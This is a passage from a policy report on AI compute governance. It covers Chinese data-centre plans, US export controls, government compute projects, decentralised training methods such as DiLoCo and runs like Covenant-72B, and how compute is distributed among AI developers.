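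The central government wants to connect these data centres. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, concentrates new data centres in eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power and land. Under a 2025 plan, the industry ministry aims to standardise connections between public computing centres by 2028, so that a company in Shanghai could rent idle chips in Gansu as easily as local ones. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused.

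The network should help with work that operators can divide into separate jobs, such as answering users' questions. It will help less with training a large model, because the hubs are far apart and their chips come from manufacturers with incompatible software.

### Do export controls work?

Supporters of export controls argue that fewer chips mean weaker models, or at least later ones. Chinese developers have complained of a shortage. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The signs that six Chinese models used Blackwell chips also suggest that developers still prefer Nvidia's hardware to domestic chips, even when it is hard to get.

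Opponents reply that developers who are short of chips learn to manage with less compute. DeepSeek trained its earlier model V3 on H800s, whose chip-to-chip connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules, and wrote special software to compensate. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND (six times active parameters times training tokens) puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half that of Apertus. Yet V3 competed with the best American models of 2024, while Apertus was well behind the leaders of its time.

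It is hard to know how much of this efficiency the controls caused, because DeepSeek, like every developer, would have had good reason to train more cheaply even with unlimited chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far larger clusters. Efficiency therefore reduces the harm that controls do to Chinese developers, but it does not by itself remove the advantage of having more chips.

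If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would gain that ability about two years after its rival. The delay may be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find. But chip controls do not keep the ability from China permanently, and the delay is shorter if smuggling or renting chips closes part of the compute gap.

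The other main objection is that controls create competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 licences partly by arguing that sales would strengthen American technology. But when the US offered H200s in 2026, Beijing held back large-scale imports even though Chinese companies needed more compute, which counts against the hope that sales would slow China's move to domestic chips. The earlier controls may have prompted Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, but lifting some of them did not reverse it.

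The cost to Nvidia may be smaller than its lobbying suggests. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips to another buyer when a licence is refused.

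Overall, the evidence indicates that export controls have delayed Chinese developers and made their work harder, but have not stopped them from training strong models or using banned chips. The case for controls is strongest for large numbers of the newest chips, where Chinese manufacturers are furthest behind.

### Compute for a single project

A government can also concentrate compute on one project of its own. The closest American example is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform for training scientific models and AI agents that help run experiments. By December 2025, 24 organisations had agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

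The largest machine announced for the department, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If each GPU is a little over twice as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, Solstice could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. The government would own a machine large enough for frontier training, although the mission's purpose is science. The order does not restrict private developers, who compete with the laboratories for Nvidia's output but also help to build the platform.

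A national crash programme would go further. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted leading AI and cloud companies to receive long-term government contracts, and AI equipment to receive the highest priority rating under defence procurement law, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Companies in the programme would then get chips before companies outside it.

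Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that China would see it as an attempt to gain permanent dominance and might sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on the programme's data centres. Their argument depends on how rivals interpret the programme, so a programme with a narrow scientific purpose would be less provocative than one that openly aimed at military superiority.

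Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European physics laboratory, whose member states share machines that few of them could afford alone. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposed a European version that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. It would give European researchers a frontier-scale cluster and leave private developers free to continue. It would affect rivals mainly by competing with them for chips, electricity and staff.

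In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training above a compute threshold, and the consortium would share the benefits of its work with them. This would end the race between developers if every important country joined and complied. But if the consortium made a mistake or a few members took control of it, no independent developer would be able to build a comparable system.

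MAGIC would also need far stronger verification than any export control, because a single hidden project could break its monopoly, while a licence system that misses a tenth of the chips still has some value. Inspectors would have to find large clusters in every country, as well as any group that had learned to train a model on chips spread across several sites.

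## Training on scattered, separately owned computers

Most of the rules described so far are based on the assumption that training a powerful model requires at least one very large cluster. Decentralised training could weaken that assumption by spreading the training of one model across computers in many places, often with different owners, connected by ordinary internet links. Startups and volunteers have already trained language models with tens of billions of parameters this way.

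### Why ordinary training needs one fast cluster

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, each group computes a correction for every parameter. This set of corrections, called the gradient, is as large as the model. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way, and no group can start the next step until it receives the average.

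According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one cluster exchange tens of gigabytes. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers.

Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each. The gradient is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a link of one gigabit per second. If the chips need 10 seconds to compute each step, the share of time they spend waiting is:

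Exchange at every step: 160 ÷ (10 + 160) = 94 per cent

Exchange every 500 steps: 160 ÷ (5,000 + 160) = 3 per cent

A common method of averaging sends about twice as much data over each link, which would raise these figures to 97 and 6 per cent. Home connections are even slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections, with an exchange at every step, would take about 5,000 years.

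Ordinary training also stalls when a single chip fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Meta could replace the broken hardware and restart from a saved copy of the model, but people who lend their computers over the internet may leave without warning and never come back.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

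Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, to make exchanges much rarer. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps. It uses an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.
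3. Site i subtracts its new parameters, θᵢ, from the old ones and sends only the difference.
4. The system averages the differences from all k sites: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every site receives the result for the next round.

DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the model moves further in directions that successive rounds have in common. If the optimiser simply subtracted Δ, the new parameters would be the average of all the sites' parameters. Nesterov momentum worked best of the outer optimisers the researchers tried.

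In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30, so DiLoCo did slightly better with 500 times less communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

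These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and later research found that the method makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If efficiency fell by the same factor with every eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

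Sites can also make each message smaller. SparseLoCo, a later variant of DiLoCo, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so every group of 4,096 takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes.

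Another approach is to divide the model itself, with each participant holding a few layers and passing its results to whoever holds the next ones. A consumer GPU can then help train a model that would not fit in its memory. Avraham and colleagues compress these results about a hundredfold. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so slow links are less of a problem for larger models.

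### Models trained over the internet

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch. The last column uses the formula 6ND.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
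| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10²² |

Only the first two models in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT series were trained in a decentralised way. Sites training INTELLECT-1 worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates. The model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Epoch AI rates it about level with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used a similar amount of compute. INTELLECT-1 was therefore weak for its size but not for the compute used to train it.

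Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* describes a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could contribute to. The run started from an existing open-weight model and covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that score well. This stage suits slow links because separate machines can produce the attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines took part. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the result seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, for unclear reasons. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on centralised hardware, so its quality is little evidence of how well decentralised training works.

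Nous Research runs a network called Psyche. Its Consilience model scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous had more success with Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model that it adapted from an existing open-weight one. Nous's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company trained Hermes twice, once in the usual way and once on 24 Psyche nodes in scattered data centres, and that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. The two training runs also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scattering the chips.

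Covenant-72B is the largest run for which the developer has published full details. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored slightly lower than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. This is a good result for the method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far behind the best models when Covenant-72B came out in March 2026.

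Anyone could join the Covenant run, but participants were expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. Even eight older H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $240,000. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. The batch sizes and timings in the paper imply that together they performed about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, as much as about 170 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

Lidin and colleagues say the chips computed for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the download limit of 500 megabits per second in the same paper. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about two gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. But even with a ten-minute wait, the chips would have been busy two-thirds of the time.

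Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of volunteers sharing ordinary computers. Most contributors used consumer GPUs on internet connections, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a centralised H100 system. Its training error stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run.

Pluralis's next run trained a larger model but was much shorter. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, Pluralis-13B trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026 as a test of new software. That is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

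Two other groups claim larger models. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile, and promises to publish a retrained version. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, reports a 100-billion-parameter training run by the company Macrocosmos. Parameter counts alone do not establish a record, because a developer can train a very large model on very little text.

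### Checking and paying strangers

A stranger's computer may be faulty, and its owner may try to damage the model or copy somebody else's work to collect a reward. Early projects avoided most of these problems by admitting only people they knew. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which approved volunteers took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken a server with eight older GPUs more than three months. The project assumed all the volunteers' calculations were correct.

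Covenant-72B needed stronger checks because it was open to anyone. A program called Gauntlet scored the participants' updates in each round:

1. It checked that each participant was active and working from the current version of the model.
2. For some participants, it applied the update to the model and measured how much its predictions improved on a small sample of text.
3. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An update that helped more with the other data received a negative score, because the participant had probably not done the assigned work.
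4. It chose up to 20 updates with the best scores. The system then scaled them so that no single participant could dominate the average.

On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and 17 had theirs accepted. Testing an update on a small sample takes far less computation than repeating 20 minutes of training, but it proves less, because an update could improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and still introduce a hidden fault.

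Pluralis checks a contributor's software before admitting the machine, then assigns it to the part of the training run that most needs another machine. The system skips machines that don't respond and temporarily bans those that fail to process their data. The software check provides limited protection because contributors control their own computers and consumer GPUs lack most of the protections described earlier for data-centre chips.

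Participants in the Covenant run earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain that issues tokens for contributions to AI projects. This can attract people who would not contribute for free, but it ties the supply of compute to the token's price. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company, reports that Bittensor's token rose from $180 to more than $332 as news of the model spread. A fall in price could drive participants away. During the run, lower participation forced the team to lengthen its training schedule.

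Psyche also uses the Solana blockchain to record the state of the run that participants have agreed on, while machines send updates directly to each other. Pluralis hopes to reward contributors through shared ownership. If each machine holds only part of a model and nobody can extract the rest, the people who trained the model could keep its commercial value. But in the Pluralis-8B run, the company itself operated the first and last parts of the model and the service that saved copies of it.

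### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, such as Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years. Covenant-72B, published three months later, is not evidence of faster progress. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which was already eight months old. If frontier training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest by then used about 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

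Epoch AI thinks developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models over the internet despite slow links, although nobody has tested all of them together at scale. Getting enough people to contribute chips may be harder. The world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of it, but most owners already use their chips or rent them out.

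Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins for medical research, gives a rough idea of how much computing power a network could collect. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that fast would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so the same machines would probably train a model much more slowly.

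The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI data centre that could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The upper figure seems unlikely without a reward as attractive as Bitcoin's, because Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models and somebody would have to buy new ones. Epoch AI expects decentralised training to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

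### One company linking its own data centres

A company that owns several large data centres can also train one model across them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides.

These companies' main motive is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that supplying five gigawatts in one place is harder than spreading the demand over several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

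Large companies, which can afford private fibre, also benefit from the research that helps volunteers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presented a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips do not have to wait for one another. According to NeuronFeed, this version needs 0.84 gigabits per second to connect eight data centres, compared with 198 for the conventional method. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88 per cent of its efficiency, while the conventional method kept 27 per cent.

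A company with a dozen huge data centres is much easier to regulate than thousands of volunteers, because each site is still hard to hide and one company is responsible for the whole run. A state that wants to break an agreement is a harder case. Scher and Thiergart suppose that dividing a run among 20 data centres would cost 30 per cent more than centralising it, an increase that a government could easily afford.

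### Rules that assume concentration

Rules that apply a threshold to each site are the most vulnerable to distributed training. According to Ansari, the US executive order of 2023 required reports on clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That computing speed equals the peak of about 100,000 H100s. Even before the order was revoked, this requirement would not have covered a training run that used many smaller clusters.

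Detecting clusters by their power use or size has a similar weakness. A large cluster is easy to spot, but a single server with eight H100s draws only about as much power as five electric heaters. If developers can combine small clusters, inspectors have to monitor those too. Scher and Thiergart warn that even modest progress in distributed training could make verification very invasive.

DiLoCo weakens export controls and hardware limits that slow the connections between chips, such as fixed sets. It does not reduce the total computation needed for training, so a country with fewer chips is still at a disadvantage. Kryś and colleagues add that leading companies can quickly adopt any improvement that volunteers discover. They suggest that export controls focus more on memory speed and the connections inside each server, which still matter when the links between sites are slow.

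A decentralised run may also be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a future network in which participants coordinate directly, with no company in charge, although no project had achieved this by 2025. The runs of 2026 still depended on identifiable organisations that a court could order to stop. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage from the US company Cloudflare, and Pluralis controlled who could join its run.

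The law can cover scattered training runs by counting compute per model, as the EU does, because a run's total is the same whether the chips are in one building or a thousand. Baker and colleagues similarly define a large-scale cluster by its total number of chips, even if they are in many places. Under either approach, somebody still has to report the run or discover it.

Another response is to regulate chip holdings before anyone uses the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in several proposed treaties. The strictest, by Scher and others, would monitor or license anyone with computing power equal to 16 H100s, as well as any training run above 10²² FLOP. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. All four runs in the table above would need monitoring or a licence, but none would be banned.

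The limit on holdings, 16 H100s, would apply to the Covenant participants, since eight B200s are about as powerful as 18 H100s. It would not apply to most of Pluralis's contributors, whose consumer GPUs are far below it. Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000, so the limit would also apply to many university departments and small companies that take no part in decentralised training. Two other proposals in the comparison start regulating training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times higher, and would not cover any of the four runs.

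How low a limit should be depends on what decentralised models add to the risk. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments may not need to intervene if these models stay well behind the frontier and people can develop adequate defences in the meantime. On present evidence, decentralised training is a weak reason to monitor every owner of 16 chips, because the best-documented model trained this way is roughly as capable as one Meta released for download in 2023.

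## Who can develop advanced AI under each arrangement

The participants who trained Covenant-72B had combined computing power equal to about 170 H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, ten thousand times as many. An arrangement can add a new developer of advanced AI only if it closes a gap of this size or makes it possible to develop advanced AI with far less computing power.

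### The present distribution of compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. India has 1.6 per cent, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so that they can be added together. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China would then have had about two million, slightly more than OpenAI alone used. Chinese companies can use more than that because they also rent chips abroad.

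Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at about five million H100-equivalents. But owning chips is a separate business from developing leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google DeepMind uses less than a third of the compute Google owns. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

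| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians total about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise concludes that frontier developers probably use less than half of AI compute, although their share is growing.

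A country can have little control over the data centres on its territory. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three things a government might want: AI data centres inside the country, domestic owners for them, and a domestic chip supplier. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they surveyed nine large cloud companies and found 132 cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries. Only 24 of these countries had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries had both the data centres and domestic companies to run them.

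The US had 26 of the 132 cloud regions where customers can rent AI chips, about a fifth, although it has nearly three-quarters of the compute. The count doesn't measure how many chips each region has. The survey also leaves out companies' private clusters and smaller local cloud providers.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the US and found that US companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. US law may therefore reach customers of these US-operated data centres even if no chip crosses another border.

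Universities are further behind than most countries. The largest award on Isambard-AI, 1.4 million GPU hours, equals about 50 minutes of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. That capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, while the British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Researchers cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) call this gap the "compute divide". The paper puts the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and the reported cost of GPT-4 three years later at up to $100 million. A group of universities might have raised enough to train GPT-3, but could hardly have raised $100 million.

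### The access and performance effects

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so universities and small companies might be expected to catch up. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why they may not. An investment i buys a compute budget b, and the developer's training methods turn that budget into a performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

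Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Both improvements have an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Both also have a performance effect, because a given investment buys a better model. The developers with the most money can therefore reach abilities that nobody had before.

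Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed ability threefold each year. A run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need much less three years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Isambard-AI could complete the smaller run in about three weeks, compared with 17 months for the original. But training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After three years at that rate, the leader's run would have grown 125-fold, to more than 10²⁸ FLOP, and the leader would have the better methods too. That is more than 3,000 times the compute of the university's smaller run, which would only match what the leader had achieved three years earlier.

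Smaller developers catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a large budget now buys almost no advantage in that task. But in trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model may win every time. Leaders can also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for instance by building a model into products people already use.

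In the basic model, everyone learns of better methods at the same time, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows the access effect but leaves the performance effect intact for the company that made the discovery.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

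Many estimates are close to the threefold rate in the example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues, a halving every eight months from Epoch AI, and a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5-fold.

Two other studies produce much higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Their direct estimates of the yearly fall in compute range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they consider these estimates quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.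 Its headline figure of 60-fold depends on subjective weights for each level, and the median is 16-fold.

The last column below gives the time until the largest award on Isambard-AI, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is enough for a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the award is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 5.6 years |
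| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.6 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, median | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | 1 year |

The estimates may disagree partly because they count different things as progress. A developer who follows others can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Both reduce the compute the follower needs for training, so an estimate of catch-up speed includes them, but neither would help a developer working alone. The higher figures may describe fairly well how fast an ability spreads while developers can copy strong models, but they would be a poor guide if leading companies restricted access.

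Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. One well-known estimate puts the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be only 20-fold over ten years for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the measured gain at large scale came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An H100 completes 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than half a minute, so the finding matters little to a national research cluster, but it suggests that the largest developers benefit most from new methods.

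### How far open-weight models trail

If a developer publishes an advanced model's parameters, people can also obtain the model without training one. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the American lead over China gives a rough idea of how long they have to wait. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress puts that lead at about six and a half months. The institute calculates that the roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would be worth 13 months by itself, and that Chinese developers recover about half of this through distillation from American models.

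The 13-month figure is consistent with the lower estimates of efficiency gains. To close a 16-fold gap in that time, a follower needs its compute, multiplied by its gains from better methods, to grow about 13-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows four- or fivefold, the product grows 12- to 15-fold. With constant compute, a follower would need two and a half years if its methods improved threefold a year.

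The lag varies by ability. A joint US and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, performed significantly below the latest American models on cyber tasks. If distillation closes half the gap, American companies could also lengthen the lag by making their models' answers harder to collect.

### Whom each arrangement adds or removes

The times below show how long a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take under each arrangement. They assume that every chip works on the run at 40 per cent utilisation.

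| Who has the chips | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 8 days |
| Solstice, the planned US government machine | About 220,000 | 2 months |
| G42 in Abu Dhabi, under its 2025 US authorisation | About 88,000 | 5½ months |
| IndiaAI Mission, if its chips match the H100 | 38,000 | More than a year |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 7 years |
| Covenant-72B's average participants | About 170 | More than 200 years |

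These are lower limits because OpenAI could not use its whole capacity without cutting off its customers, and India's chips are in separate private data centres.

Public compute has mostly brought in researchers and teams building smaller models, such as the Swiss team behind Apertus. Safety researchers benefit when they are awarded computing time, or when a team publishes enough about its model for others to study it. But no public programme has yet produced a frontier developer. The EU expects its gigafactories to help produce one. Each would have about 100,000 chips, enough to match Grok 4's training run in a few months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, however, they will be about 25 times the size of Grok 4's by mid-2027.

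Export licensing lets companies that the US government approves, such as G42, develop advanced AI, and makes it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, show that the US received 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Supporters of export controls wanted this kind of shift, but the controls may not be the main cause. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major technology companies.

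Verifiable hardware would not give anyone more chips. It would mainly exclude developers who want to train in secret or on smuggled hardware, and it might let in some foreign buyers if governments accepted proof of how chips are used in place of an export ban. Outside safety researchers could gain access to closed models through confidential testing, which has only been piloted so far. Governments would learn much more about who is training what, but this would not enable them to train models themselves.

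Limits built into chips would go further, because whoever signs the licences could decide how many frontier developers there are. A fixed set would not affect a small company that needs only a few dozen chips, but a licence that every chip has to renew would also affect people who only run open-weight models. These are predictions, since no government has yet required such limits.

Decentralised training has let a few startups, and the people who contribute machines to them, train models, but at a scale far below the frontier. A single international project such as MAGIC, which no group of governments has tried, would create one very large developer and ban all others from developing advanced AI.

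A developer's decision to publish a model's weights matters more to users of open-weight models than any of these programmes. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, anyone with enough hardware could run a model they could not have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible, so later rules can affect only models not yet published. If a policy persuaded a few leading developers to stop publishing, these users would probably lose more than a public compute programme could give them.

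### What developers need besides chips

A newcomer with 145,000 H100s for 100 days would have enough compute for a training run of Grok 4's size, but would be unlikely to produce a comparable model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and less on final training runs. The newcomer would need extra chips to find out which methods work, or staff who already know. Leading companies attract many of these researchers and publish less of what they discover, so this knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs.

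SpaceX's experience is a hint that getting chips can be easier than finding a use for them. It has expanded its data centres quickly for SpaceXAI, but now rents some of the capacity to other companies, including the rival developers Anthropic and Google. It may need the income, or those rivals may earn more from the chips than its own laboratory can.

Data can also limit a developer. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and researchers warned in 2022 that developers could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. Developers can train better models from the same supply by selecting text more carefully. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the American nonprofit Ai2, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful pruning and curation of its training data. This is encouraging for small developers, but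 the benchmarks do not cover everything a model can do, and parameter count is a poor guide to training compute.

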